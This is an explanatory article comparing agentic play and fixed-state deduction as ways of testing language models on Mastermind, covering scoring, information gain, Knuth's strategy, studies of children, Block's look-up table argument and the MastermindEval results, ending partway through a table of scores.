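# Agentic and deductive-inference evaluation of language models in games

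## Two ways to test a language model with a game

Researchers test language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with games as well as exam questions. A game has fixed rules and a clear result, so a short program can run and score it without a human judge. In the board game Mastermind, for example, one player hides a code, which is a row of coloured pegs, and the other tries to find it by guessing. A model can play the guesser, choosing every guess itself and winning if it names the code before its guesses run out. Researchers can also give a model someone else's guesses, with the feedback on each, and ask it to name the code.

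In an agentic evaluation, the model plays a game over many turns and chooses every move itself. In a deductive-inference evaluation, the testers give the model a position or record of play they prepared in advance, and it must say what follows from it. Both names go back to *MastermindEval*, in which Golde, Haller and colleagues (2025) tested models on Mastermind both ways and called the prepared version "deductive reasoning evaluation". The model has to find the hidden code in either test, but in the agentic one it must decide what to guess next as well as work out what the feedback implies. The same split exists in other games, such as chess, where a model can play a whole game against an opponent or look for a forced checkmate in a single position.

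### The rules of Mastermind

The codemaker fills *c* positions with pegs in any of *n* colours. Colours may repeat, so there are *n*ᶜ possible codes. The standard game has four positions and six colours, which makes 6⁴ = 1,296 codes. After each guess, the codemaker announces the number of black hits, which are pegs of the right colour in the right position, and white hits, which are pegs of a right colour in the wrong position. No peg may count twice.

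That last condition is hard to put into words. Knuth (1976) complained in *The Computer as Master Mind* that the manufacturer had not managed to do so, and defined it arithmetically. Each colour contributes the smaller of two counts, how often it occurs in the code and how often it occurs in the guess. The sum over all colours is the total number of hits, and subtracting the black hits gives the white hits.

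Knuth writes the colours as digits from 1 to 6. Suppose the code is 2532 and the guess is 3523. Only the second position matches, so the guess scores one black. Ignoring position, the code and the guess share one 2, one 3 and one 5, which makes three colour matches. Subtracting the one black leaves two white. The second 3 in the guess scores nothing because the code has only one 3. The guesser learns "one black, two white" and has to work out which pegs scored.

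Each answer shrinks the set of remaining candidates, the codes still consistent with all feedback so far. Knuth's article contains a record of four guesses for the reader to solve:

| Guess | Feedback | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1122 | one black | 256 |
| 1344 | one white | 44 |
| 3526 | one black, two white | 7 |
| 1462 | one black, one white | 1 |

This is a fixed state, and a patient reader can solve it on paper. The feedback on 1122 means that the code contains either a single 1, in the first half, or a single 2, in the second half. If it contains the 1, that 1 is the only hit in 1344, so the code has no 3 or 4. It would also have no 2, so 3526 could score at most two hits, but it scored three. The code therefore has no 1 and a single 2, in position three or four.

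Since 1462 scored two hits and the 2 accounts for one of them, the code has a 4 or a 6 but not both. A 4 would account for the only hit of 1344, so the code could not have a 3, and 3526 would again fall short of three hits. The code therefore has a 6, no 4, and at least one 3 to explain the hit of 1344. The 2, 3 and 6 account for all three hits of 3526, so the code has no 5.

Only the positions are left to work out. The 3 in position two of 1344 earned a white hit, so position two must be 6. In 1462, either the 6 in position three or the 2 in position four is in place, but not both. If the 6 were in place, the 2 would have to be in position four, so both would be in place. The 2 is therefore in place and the 6 is not, which makes position three 3. Position one must also be 3, since 3526 has no other way to earn its black hit, so the code is 3632.

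### What the model receives and returns

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it needs a program to connect it to the game. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) call such a program a Game Master in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*. In the agentic test of Golde and colleagues, the program draws a secret code at random and sends the model an opening prompt with the rules, the allowed colours, the limit of twelve guesses and an instruction to analyse all earlier feedback step by step. The model writes its working, then its guess after the words "FINAL GUESS". The program finds the guess in the reply, scores it, adds the feedback to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, including the model's earlier working. This repeats until the model guesses the code or uses its last guess.

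*Skill-Pro* (2026), a paper on agents that learn reusable skills from experience, includes a log of one such game, in a variant with four different digits and twenty turns. The model opened with 1234, got two white hits, and sent 1234 again. The program rejected the repeat and asked for another guess. Later the model tried 1356, which got one black and three white, and 3216, which got three black and no white. Those two answers determine the code. Four hits for 1356 mean that the digits are 1, 3, 5 and 6. Since the code has no 2, the three black hits for 3216 must be 3, 1 and 6. The 5 therefore goes in position two, and the code is 3516. The model instead sent 3216 again, and the game ended.

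The same moment of the game becomes a deductive-inference test when the two guesses and their feedback are put into a fresh prompt that asks for the code. The model replies once, and its reply is compared with the right answer. Golde and colleagues produced their fixed states with an algorithm from Knuth's article, which picks the guess whose worst possible feedback leaves the fewest candidates. They stopped each game once only one code remained and gave the model one attempt to name it. Because the feedback in Mastermind is exact, the answer then follows with certainty. Some other guessing games described as deduction don't offer that certainty. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) notes that in one such game the player gets incomplete and often uncertain replies and so looks for the most plausible answer, which is abduction.

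The software around a model is called its scaffold, or harness. The one just described is thin, since it only carries messages, scores guesses and keeps the conversation together. A thicker scaffold could keep a list of the remaining candidates or search for the best next guess, and would then deserve part of the credit for a win. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that any agent's score is a score for the harness and the model together. It adds that mistakes can propagate and compound over many turns. A model that misreads its second answer in Mastermind may base its next five guesses on a false premise, whereas a test that starts from a fixed state gives the model a correct record of the game so far.

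Many current models are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long intermediate work before answering. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes the usual method as training on many examples of such work, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards the model for producing it. A model performs a fixed number of computing steps for each word or fragment it produces, and Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that this cannot in general accommodate a search whose length depends on the problem. Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit because the model can build each line on the ones before. The solution to Knuth's puzzle above has about a dozen intermediate steps. A model tested on a fixed state has to work through such steps only once, while a model playing a game has to do so before every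 guess.

### Four sources of a good result

A model that names the right code may have found it through inference, strategy, recall or luck, and usually through some mixture of these.

Inference is working out what the state already implies, as in the solution of Knuth's puzzle. Strategy is choosing moves, including moves made only to gain information. For example, seven codes remained after Knuth's first three guesses, and his fourth, 1462, was not one of them. It could not win on that turn, but each of the seven codes would have produced a different answer, which guaranteed a win on the fifth guess. The more natural choice, one of the seven such as 4625, could have won immediately. But 3632 and 3662 would both have produced the same answer to it, one black and one white, so the player might have needed a sixth guess. A player who reads every answer perfectly may still be bad at strategy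 and waste turns on guesses that rule out almost nothing.

Recall is producing a move or an answer because the same or a very similar case was in the training data. A model that opens Mastermind with 1122 may have worked out that this guess divides the codes well, or it may have seen the advice in training, since Knuth's strategy opens this way and encyclopaedia articles repeat it. As a test item, the puzzle above has the same weakness, because its answer has been in print for fifty years. Nwadike and colleagues separate near-verbatim memorisation, which tends to fail once the wording changes, from looser association, which survives a paraphrase. In their example, a new school maths problem may still take real work for a model that has seen three of the same type, but a model that has seen ten thousand can solve it from habit, even though that exact problem has never been printed.

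Luck matters more when a game has fewer possible codes. The standard game has 1,296, so a player who ignores all feedback and only avoids repeating a guess finds the code within twelve guesses less than 1% of the time. With two positions and four colours there are only 16 codes, so one first guess in sixteen is right. Golde and colleagues excluded games that a model won on its first guess and replayed them, which removes lucky first guesses from the score but leaves lucky second and third guesses in it.

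Repeated tries have a similar effect across whole games. Anthropic's engineers distinguish the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. A model that wins 75% of its games has about a 98% chance of winning at least one of three independent games, and about a 42% chance of winning all three. A report that a model "can solve" a game may be based on either measure.

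### What counts as having reasoned

Researchers in this field do not agree on what "reasoning" means. Højer finds definitions that range from following formal rules to relying on intuition and common sense, and argues that researchers now apply the word to a format of output, regardless of the process that produced it. Højer prefers the term "inference". *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues the opposite view, that a model which works through a problem using its own intermediate outputs is doing part of what people do when they reason, and that this part should be called reasoning.

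A comparison of game tests does not need to settle that dispute. For its purposes, a model has reasoned if it reaches a conclusion from the state and the rules in a way that also works on new cases, whether or not the process resembles human thought. A case can be new in small or large ways. Swapping two colours throughout a Mastermind record, or listing the guesses in another order, does not change the logic of the deduction, so the answer should change by the same swap of colours or not at all. Højer proposes a similar measure of how far a model's output shifts under changes that preserve the logic. A longer code is a more demanding kind of new case because the rules stay the same while the amount of work grows.

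No finite number of new cases can prove the point, however. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) takes up an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke about someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. That person's record fits both addition and "quus", an invented operation that agrees with addition below 57 and gives 5 for everything else. Mastermind has a less contrived equivalent. A model might count a white hit for every misplaced peg whose colour occurs anywhere in the code. This agrees with the real rule as long as neither code nor guess repeats a colour, so a test without repeats would never expose the error, however many rows it had. For the code 2532 and the guess 3523, the model would give three white hits instead of the correct two.

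Barman and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unseen examples is not enough by itself, and that testers should systematically extend the range of cases. Whether a model "reasoned" is therefore a matter of degree. The evidence that it did grows stronger as it keeps succeeding on cases further from anything it is likely to have been trained on, and a single correct code is very weak evidence.

### Two complaints

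Golde and colleagues separated the two tests because, they argue, earlier game benchmarks that look only at who won cannot distinguish a model that pursues a strategy from one that reproduces good moves memorised in training. Games against an opponent make this harder to distinguish, since the opponent's moves influence the model's. In a test with a fixed game state, the model does not choose the moves, so a poor earlier guess cannot cause a wrong answer. The model could still rely on recall, however. Golde and colleagues concede that they did not establish whether the training data included Mastermind games, and that they cannot rule out pattern-matching in either test.

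Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, make the opposite criticism, that most tests give the model all the information it needs and don't test whether it can find that information itself. A model might deduce the code from every finished Mastermind record it is given, yet be unable to choose a good second guess when playing the game.

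## What a win and a correct deduction can each show

The smallest version of Mastermind that Golde and colleagues used has two positions and four colours, which gives only 16 possible codes. A reader can work through the whole game on paper to see what a player must do to win, and how much of that work remains when someone else has already made the guesses.

### Remaining candidates and information gain

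All 16 codes are candidates before the first guess. Each answer can remove candidates but never restore them, leaving only the codes that fit all the feedback so far.

Suppose that *N* candidates remain, all equally likely, and the player makes a guess. Each possible answer *r* would leave some number *n*ᵣ of them. No code belongs to two of these groups, so the sizes add up to *N*, and the player gets answer *r* with probability *n*ᵣ/*N*. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, one bit being the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The player starts with log₂ *N* bits and has log₂ *n*ᵣ left after answer *r*, a reduction of log₂(*N*/*n*ᵣ). The information gain of the guess is the average reduction over all the answers:

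information gain = Σ (*n*ᵣ/*N*) × log₂(*N*/*n*ᵣ)

The same formula gives the entropy of the answer, which measures how hard the answer is to predict. A player who already knows the answer learns nothing from hearing it.

In the 16-code game there are really only two ways to open, with two different colours or with the same colour twice:

| Answer | Codes left after (1,2) | Codes left after (1,1) |
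|---|---|---|
| two black | 1 | 1 |
| one black | 6 | 6 |
| two white | 1 | cannot occur |
| one white | 4 | cannot occur |
| no hits | 4 | 9 |
| **Information gain** | **2.03 bits** | **1.25 bits** |

For (1,2), the two groups of one code contribute 1/16 × 4 = 0.25 bits each, the two groups of four contribute 4/16 × 2 = 0.5 bits each, and the group of six contributes about 0.53. The total is about 2.03 bits, roughly half of the player's initial 4 bits of uncertainty. The (1,1) opening does worse because more than half the time it scores nothing and leaves nine codes.

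### One game, move by move

Suppose the player opens with (1,2) and gets one white. Either the 1 belongs in position two or the 2 belongs in position one, but not both, since that would have given two whites. The four remaining codes are (3,1), (4,1), (2,3) and (2,4).

The player now tries (2,3). If that is the code, the answer is two black. If the code is (2,4), the answer is one black; if it is (3,1), one white; and if it is (4,1), nothing. The guess separates all four candidates, so it gains the full two bits and the player is certain to win by the third guess. If the guess scores nothing, the code has no 2 and no 3, so the white hit in the first guess must have come from the 1, which goes in position two. Position one cannot also be 1, because that would have scored a black, so it must be 4 and the code is (4,1).

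The fixed-state task consists only of that last step. Choosing (2,3) is a matter of strategy, and the player could have chosen worse. Guessing (3,4) could not win and would split the four candidates into two pairs, gaining one bit. Guessing (1,3) would separate all four and gain two bits, as (2,3) does, but the first answer has already ruled it out as the code, while (2,3) has a one in four chance of winning immediately. On average the player needs 1.75 more guesses with (2,3), 2 with (1,3) and 2.5 with (3,4). Information gain is therefore a good guide to the quality of a guess, but it does not account for the chance that the guess is right.

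### Knuth's rule and its rivals

Knuth instead chose the guess that makes the largest *n*ᵣ as small as possible. His rule breaks ties in favor of a guess that could itself be the code, then by numerical order. In the 16-code game, the largest group has six codes after (1,2) and nine after (1,1), so Knuth's rule gives (1,2) as the opening, the same as information gain.

In standard Mastermind, Knuth's opening, 1122, has a better worst case than 1234 but gains less information on average. It leaves at most 256 of the 1,296 codes, whereas 1234 leaves 312 if it scores two white. But 1234 has more possible answers and spreads the codes over them more evenly, so it gains about 3.06 bits on average, compared with 2.89 for 1122. Knuth concluded that a player who opens with 1234 probably cannot guarantee a win in five guesses.

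Knuth also pointed out that his strategy is not quite the best on average. At one point, only the codes 2212, 4212, 5212 and 6212 remain. The guess 1145 splits them into two pairs, while 4222 splits them into groups of one, one and two. The largest group has two codes either way, so the rule treats the guesses as equal and picks 1145 because it is the smaller number, although 4222 would usually finish the game sooner.

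The gap between worst case and average can be much larger. *Permutation Wordle* (Kutin, Smithline and Vatter, 2026) analyses a game in which the secret is an ordering of the numbers 1 to *n* and each answer shows which positions are right. One strategy is to guess all 1s, then all 2s, and so on, which takes exactly *n* guesses every time. Another first guesses the numbers in order, then after each answer keeps those that are right and shifts the others one place along. It also takes *n* guesses at worst, but averages only (*n* + 1)/2, which is five guesses for nine numbers.

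Kutin and colleagues prove that no strategy beats this second strategy, even if the player may make guesses that they know cannot be the secret. In ordinary Wordle, however, the strongest players do better when they can drop letters they have already found to test new ones. Some games reward a player for giving up a chance to win in exchange for information, and others never do. The choice of game therefore limits how much strategy a test can detect.

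The number of guesses allowed also limits what a win can show. In the 16-code game, a player with no strategy who names any remaining candidate each turn will always win by the tenth guess, because a first miss leaves at most nine candidates and each further guess removes at least itself. Golde and colleagues allow twelve guesses, so a win in this game, their smallest, is no evidence of strategy. A loss points to faulty inference or to something more basic, such as a badly formatted guess. A player who opens with (1,2) and continues well needs at most four guesses and about 2.8 on average, so the number of guesses is better evidence of strategy than the solve rate.

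### What a blind player would score

Winning does not require inference either, since a player who ignores all feedback sometimes finds the code. Golde and colleagues do not report a score for such a player, so the calculation here is not theirs, though it uses only their rules.

Since wins on the first guess do not count, that guess is always wrong, and the code is equally likely to be any of the other *N* − 1. The player has eleven guesses left, all different, and finds the code with probability 11/(*N* − 1):

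| Positions and colours | Number of codes | Blind-guess baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 16 | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| 3 and 5 | 125 | 11/124 = 0.09 |
| 4 and 6 | 1,296 | 11/1,295 = 0.008 |

A solve rate of 0.73 is thus no evidence of deduction in the smallest game, though it would be impressive in the other two. Even a player who forgets its guesses and picks at random each time would win the smallest game about half the time. Golde and colleagues had each model play 100 games, and over that many, a blind player's solve rate in the smallest game would usually fall between 0.65 and 0.82. Several of the models they tested scored in or below that range.

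The single-attempt test has a much lower baseline. A blind answer is right about once in 16 in the smallest game and once in 1,296 in the standard one. A model with a solve rate of 0.50 in both tests of the smallest game would do about eight times better than a blind player in the single-attempt test, but worse than a blind player in the other test.

### What else changes between the two tests

A fixed-state test takes the choice of guesses away from the model, but several other things change along with it:

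| | Agentic evaluation | Deductive-inference evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the guesses | the model | Knuth's algorithm |
| Attempts at the code | up to twelve | one |
| Prompts | one for each guess | one in total |
| Earlier text in view | the model's own working and guesses | the prepared record only |
| Candidates left when the model answers | any number | exactly one |

The number of attempts matters most for an unreliable model. A model that finds the code from a complete record half the time scores 0.50 with one attempt and 0.88 with three, if its errors are independent.

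A model's own earlier text can help it as well as hurt it. If the model correctly worked out two turns ago that the code contains no 3, it can reuse that conclusion, whereas a model given a fixed state has to derive everything from scratch.

The fixed states can also be harder or easier than the states a model reaches in play. A fixed state always requires a complete deduction, whereas a player with four candidates left can win by guessing one of them. Knuth's algorithm also produces short records with little redundant information. A model that plays badly builds up a longer record with more overlap, so it may miss what one answer implies and still find the solution from the others, but it has more text to check.

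Subtracting a model's score on fixed states from its score in whole games does not measure strategy. The model may do better in whole games just because it gets extra attempts. To separate the causes, a tester would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by allowing several attempts at the same fixed state.

In people, at least, the two abilities are connected. *Conditional reasoning processes in a logical deduction game* (2001) describes two experiments on reasoning with "if" statements and play in Mastermind. In the first, the only errors associated with the number of guesses people made were in modus tollens, the step from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". Mastermind players need this step constantly. For example, if the code had a 3, a guess containing a 3 would have scored. The guess scored nothing, so the code has no 3.

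### Deductive Mastermind

Far more evidence exists about people on fixed states, because Dutch schoolchildren have been solving them online since at least 2010. *An analytic tableaux model for Deductive Mastermind* (Gierasimczuk, van der Maas and Raijmakers, 2013) studies a version of the game in Math Garden, a learning system for primary schools. The child sees a row of flowers for each guess, with coloured pins for the feedback, and has one attempt to find the only code that fits. A green pin means a right flower in the right place, an orange pin means a right flower in the wrong place, and a red pin means a flower that is not in the code. Items with two places and four kinds of flower are the 16-code game with the guesses already made.

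Math Garden rates the difficulty of each item much as chess federations rate players. Items that children often fail or solve slowly get higher ratings. Gierasimczuk and colleagues took the ratings of 321 items, based on play by more than 37,000 children aged 5 to 12, and tried to predict them from the items' logic alone.

The analytic tableau method turns each clue into a statement and draws a tree of the cases the clues allow. In the worked game, (1,2) earned one white, which is orange-red in Math Garden's terms, and (2,3) earned nothing, which is red-red. The red-red clue allows only one case, in which the code has no 2 and no 3. The orange-red clue opens two branches, one with the 1 in position two and no 2, the other with the 2 in position one and no 1. The second branch contradicts the red-red clue, so it closes. Someone who started with the orange-red clue would have to keep both branches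 open until they used the red-red clue, so in the model players take the simpler kinds of feedback first. Items with larger finished trees should be harder.

In *Predicting Cognitive Difficulty of the Deductive Mastermind Game*, Zhao, van de Pol and colleagues (2018) report that the tableau model accounted for up to 75% of the variance in difficulty among 100 items, and for 66% in a later set of 355. Together, the number of clues, the number of kinds of flower, and whether the clues used every kind accounted for only 27%.

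Zhao and colleagues then tried a model with no tree. It starts with every possible code, removes those that each clue excludes, and counts the remaining candidates. Adding the average number of candidates left raised the figure from 27% to just 36%, and adding the rate at which the clues shrank the set raised it to 43%. It reached 67% only when they counted separately for each kind of feedback.

The 16-code game shows why counting the remaining candidates is not enough. After the guess (1,2), "no hits" and "one white" both leave four candidates, so each is worth two bits. But after "no hits" the player can rule out two colours, while after "one white" the player must keep two cases in mind. In the regression with separate counts of candidates, orange-red clues were associated with the largest increase in difficulty, and red-red clues had no detectable effect. Rothe, Kachergis and Raijmakers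 therefore adjust their information-based model in *The Development of Deductive Reasoning in Mastermind* for how well children can interpret the feedback.

However, a good prediction of difficulty does not reveal how children reason. The tableau model is based on case-by-case reasoning and the elimination model is not, yet the two fit almost equally well, and combining them barely improved the fit. Some children also use methods that the tableau model leaves out. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models for Predicting the Cognitive Difficulty* (Zhao, 2017) describes items in which every clue is green-red and has the same flower in second place. The flowers in first place differ, so they cannot all be right, and the green pins must refer to the shared flower. Children who notice this can skip the case-by-case work.

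Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because they can come from misreading the puzzle as well as from bad reasoning. In an earlier layout, the pins were in a row beside the flowers, and players tended to assume that the first pin belonged to the first flower, though the rules don't say so. Zhao reports that the designers moved the pins to discourage this. A child who made that mistake could reason correctly from it and still get the item wrong, and so could a language model that misread the format of a prompt.

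### Block's look-up table

The children's results leave open how a right answer came about. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argued that no number of right answers could settle this. He was criticizing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improved the test's underlying definition of intelligence so that it would not depend on a gullible judge. Under the improved definition, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that meets this definition without thinking.

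The number of conversations short enough to type in an hour is finite. A very large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which one side's replies are sensible, and store the list in a machine. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines and repeats the process. It will reply sensibly to anything, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a position he calls psychologism.

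Block also gives an example from chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He plays the first grandmaster's moves against the second, and the second's replies against the first. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones is sure of one point from the two games without understanding chess.

Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, whereas the look-up machine can only print a line that some programmer thought of. This is his answer to the objection that every machine owes its intelligence to its makers. The same distinction separates a model that works out Knuth's opening from one that recalls it.

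Another objection is that the list could not exist. Block estimates that there are around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that he is challenging a definition of intelligence, which fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. That is a fair defence of the philosophical claim, but the size of the list matters a great deal to people who test language models, because they want to know how an existing machine with limited storage got its score.

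Block also considers a definition that requires the machine to reply sensibly without an exponential search, in which each added step multiplies the work. He answers that this definition concedes his argument, since it already depends on how the machine works inside. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes the example itself, arguing that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes.

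### How large a table a game would need

A look-up table is practical for tic-tac-toe. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 grids, but only 5,478 of them can occur in a legal game. A list with a good reply to each would take less than 100 kilobytes. Never losing at tic-tac-toe therefore doesn't show whether a model reasoned about any of its moves.

Standard Mastermind can also be played from a table. Knuth published a complete strategy for it on two pages of a journal. His table gives the guesses, but he assumed that readers could work out the remaining candidates themselves, and he did not name them where only one or two were left. A player using the table therefore doesn't need to devise a strategy but still has to make the inferences. A longer table, with one line for each of the 1,296 codes and at most five guesses per line, would make the inferences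 unnecessary too.

This table can be so small because the player chooses the guesses and so reaches only positions the table covers. A tester who supplies the guesses can remove that advantage. Four randomly chosen guesses can form 1,296⁴ sequences, about 2.8 trillion, even before counting the answers. Fixed states from Knuth's algorithm are much less varied. If the program breaks ties the same way every time, as Knuth's did, each code leads to exactly one record, so the standard game yields at most 1,296 records. In that respect, a fixed-state test built with the algorithm is no better protected against recall than the game itself.

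Chess is far too large to store in a table. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, a game of 40 moves by each side can be played in 30⁸⁰ ways, or roughly 10¹¹⁸. A table of positions would be smaller, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position, but there are still more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions. At one byte each, they would fill more than 10³¹ ten-terabyte disks.

A language model that plays well from chess positions nobody has recorded must have some method that covers many positions at once. That method might be careful calculation or a collection of rough habits that often work, and the size of the lookup table cannot show which. Block anticipated the second possibility with a hybrid machine that has a modest number of stored conversations and a set of tricks for everything else. A chess equivalent would play memorised openings and then fall back on rules of thumb,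 so its first twenty moves might look like a master's.

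## Mastermind tested both ways

Golde and colleagues released *MastermindEval* in March 2025 and presented it as a poster that year at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested twelve models: nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. Of the OpenAI models, only o3-mini is a reasoning model. Two of the open models were "distilled" versions of Qwen-2.5, given extra training on the output of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model.

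Each model played 100 games at each size, with up to twelve guesses per game. All but one of the models also got a single attempt at each of 100 fixed states. A typical item from *mastermind 24 prompt*, the released dataset of fixed states for the 16-code game, has the colours blue, purple, yellow and green, and this record:

| Guess | Feedback | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|
| purple, yellow | one black | 6 |
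| blue, yellow | no hits | 2 |
| purple, purple | one black | 1 |

The second guess rules out blue and yellow, so the black hit in the first guess came from purple in position one. The third guess shows that the code has only one purple, so position two must be green.

The research group's flair account on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site, lists between 30,400 and 37,100 such records for each of the three sizes. At the smallest size, most of these must be the same few puzzles in different colours, since Knuth's algorithm produces so few distinct records. The large number of rows makes answers harder to memorise word for word but adds almost no new logic.

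### The scores

The table gives solve rates for seven of the models. "(2,4)" means two positions and four colours. The last row shows what a player who ignores the feedback would score.

| Model | (2,4) play | (2,4) fixed | (3,5) play | (3,5) fixed | (4,6) play | (4,6) fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
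| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 distilled (7B) | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Blind player | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With 100 games, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.10 for a score near 0.50, ±0.07 for one near 0.86 and ±0.03 for one near 0.03. A gap of a few points between neighbouring models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

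In the smallest game, Qwen-2.5 7B matched the blind-guess baseline of 0.73. Only Phi-4 and the three OpenAI models clearly beat it. Six models scored clearly below it, and three of those won at most 34 games in 100, which is worse than picking a random code each turn with no memory of earlier guesses. A model can only do that badly by repeating guesses, sending guesses the program can't read, or misreading the feedback and so avoiding the right code.

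The next size up, (3,5), separates the models better. A blind player would rarely win more than 15 games in 100. Qwen-2.5 7B won 18, so it probably used some of the feedback, though its score in the smallest game didn't show this. Phi-4 won 52 and GPT-4o won 77. At (4,6), a blind player would win about one game in 100, so the 30 to 34 wins of Phi-4, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are strong evidence that they used the feedback. Qwen-2.5 7B's four wins are weak evidence, because a blind player would get that many about 1% of the time, and with twelve models tested, one could well do so by luck.

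On fixed states at (4,6), every model except o3-mini got three or fewer right out of 100. GPT-4o won a third of its standard games but could hardly ever name the code from a complete record.

### What extra tries can explain

Golde and colleagues note that models score lower on fixed states than in play, and suggest that they may need additional guesses to infer the code. A rough calculation supports this. If GPT-4o spent two guesses gathering information and then had ten independent attempts at the code, each with its success rate on fixed states, it would win practically all games at (2,4), 78% at (3,5) and 26% at (4,6). Its actual scores were 100%, 77% and 33%.

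The assumptions are crude. Errors are not independent, because a model that misreads a clue once will often misread it again, and the third guess usually comes before the feedback determines the code, though each wrong guess does bring new feedback. Still, the calculation shows that extra tries alone could produce a gap of about this size even if GPT-4o had no skill at choosing guesses, so its better scores in play are not evidence of good strategy.

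The prompts for the two tests also differ. The released prompt for fixed states lacks the step-by-step instruction in the prompt for play. It also includes the information that only one code remains, which models are not told during a game.

The secret codes also seem to differ. In play, the program draws from all possible codes, including those that repeat a colour. None of the first two dozen codes in *mastermind 24 prompt* repeats a colour, which would happen about once in a thousand times if all 16 codes were equally likely. The codes in *mastermind 57 prompt*, which have five positions and seven colours, follow the same pattern, although 85% of all codes of that size repeat a colour, compared with 72% in the standard game. A model playing whole games therefore faces repeated colours much more often than one answering from fixed states, and the rule for white hits is easiest to get wrong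 when colours repeat.

### The reversal for o3-mini

o3-mini showed the opposite pattern, solving 99 of 100 fixed states at (4,6) but winning only 86 of 100 games. If both tests were equally hard for it, a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Golde and colleagues report o3-mini's high scores on both tests but don't discuss the reversal. Their general statement that scores are lower on fixed states does not hold for this model.

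The evidence for the reversal comes from one size, (4,6), since o3-mini scored 0.99 or 1.00 in both tests of the two smaller games. Its true win rate at (4,6) may also be somewhat higher than the measured 0.86, because it won 92 of 100 games at (5,7), which should be harder. It did play worse at even larger sizes, winning 60% of games at (6,8) and 29% at (7,9), but the published results include no fixed states of those sizes for comparison.

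One of the distilled models shows a similar shift. At (2,4), the distilled 7B model, which had extra training on written reasoning, was better than the ordinary model at deducing the code from a fresh prompt but worse at playing the game. It solved 49 fixed states and won 52 games, while the ordinary model solved 25 and won 73. Both differences are well outside the margin of error, although Golde and colleagues saw no significant difference in play between Qwen-2.5 and its distilled versions.

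Bad strategy alone probably doesn't explain o3-mini's 14 lost games. A player who guesses any code that is still possible each turn will almost always finish well within twelve guesses. To lose, o3-mini would have had to make very wasteful guesses or misjudge which codes were still possible.

Mistakes of that kind are easier to make during play. The model often has to interpret the record while dozens of codes are still possible, and most of the secret codes repeat a colour. It may also have to redo its reasoning before every guess. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), a paper on chatbots that host guessing games, points out that chat systems often discard a model's hidden reasoning between turns, so the model would see its earlier guesses and the feedback but not the reasoning behind them. Golde and colleagues do not analyse the lost games, so these explanations remain untested.

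Both Phi-4 and o3-mini wrote more text as the games got larger, but o3-mini's output grew far more. Golde and colleagues suggest that o3-mini can judge how complex a task is and adjust its effort. It may also just be working through a longer list of cases, which takes more text whether or not it judged the difficulty beforehand.

### Perfect games

Some moments in play resemble the fixed-state test. In many games, the feedback eventually leaves only one possible code, and the next guess shows whether the model has identified it. Golde and colleagues call a game "perfect" if the model narrows the codes down to one and names that code on its next guess. They report a rate of perfect games for each model but do not precisely define the denominator.

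The rate is unlikely to be a share of all games. Of the fifteen games that count in the 16-code version, an efficient player who opens with (1,2) wins six by naming the right code while two or more candidates remain. Those wins are not perfect under the definition, so this player's rate would be only 0.60, while the published figure for o3-mini is 0.96. The rate makes more sense as a share of the games in which only one candidate was left before the model won.

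Some of the perfect-game rates are inconsistent with the win counts, however the rate is interpreted. A perfect game is a win, yet Qwen-2.5 7B has a perfect-game rate of 0.15 at (5,7), where it won none of its 100 games. Llama-3.1 8B has a rate of 0.10 at the same setting with only one win. The perfect-game table also includes a 14B distilled model that is missing from the main results, so the table may come partly from different runs.

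If the rates are shares of the games that reached a single candidate, they can be set beside the scores on fixed states. Each cell below gives the perfect-game rate, then the fixed-state score:

| Model | (2,4) | (3,5) | (4,6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.33 / 0.34 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.00 |
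| Phi-4 | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.21 / 0.12 | 0.10 / 0.03 |
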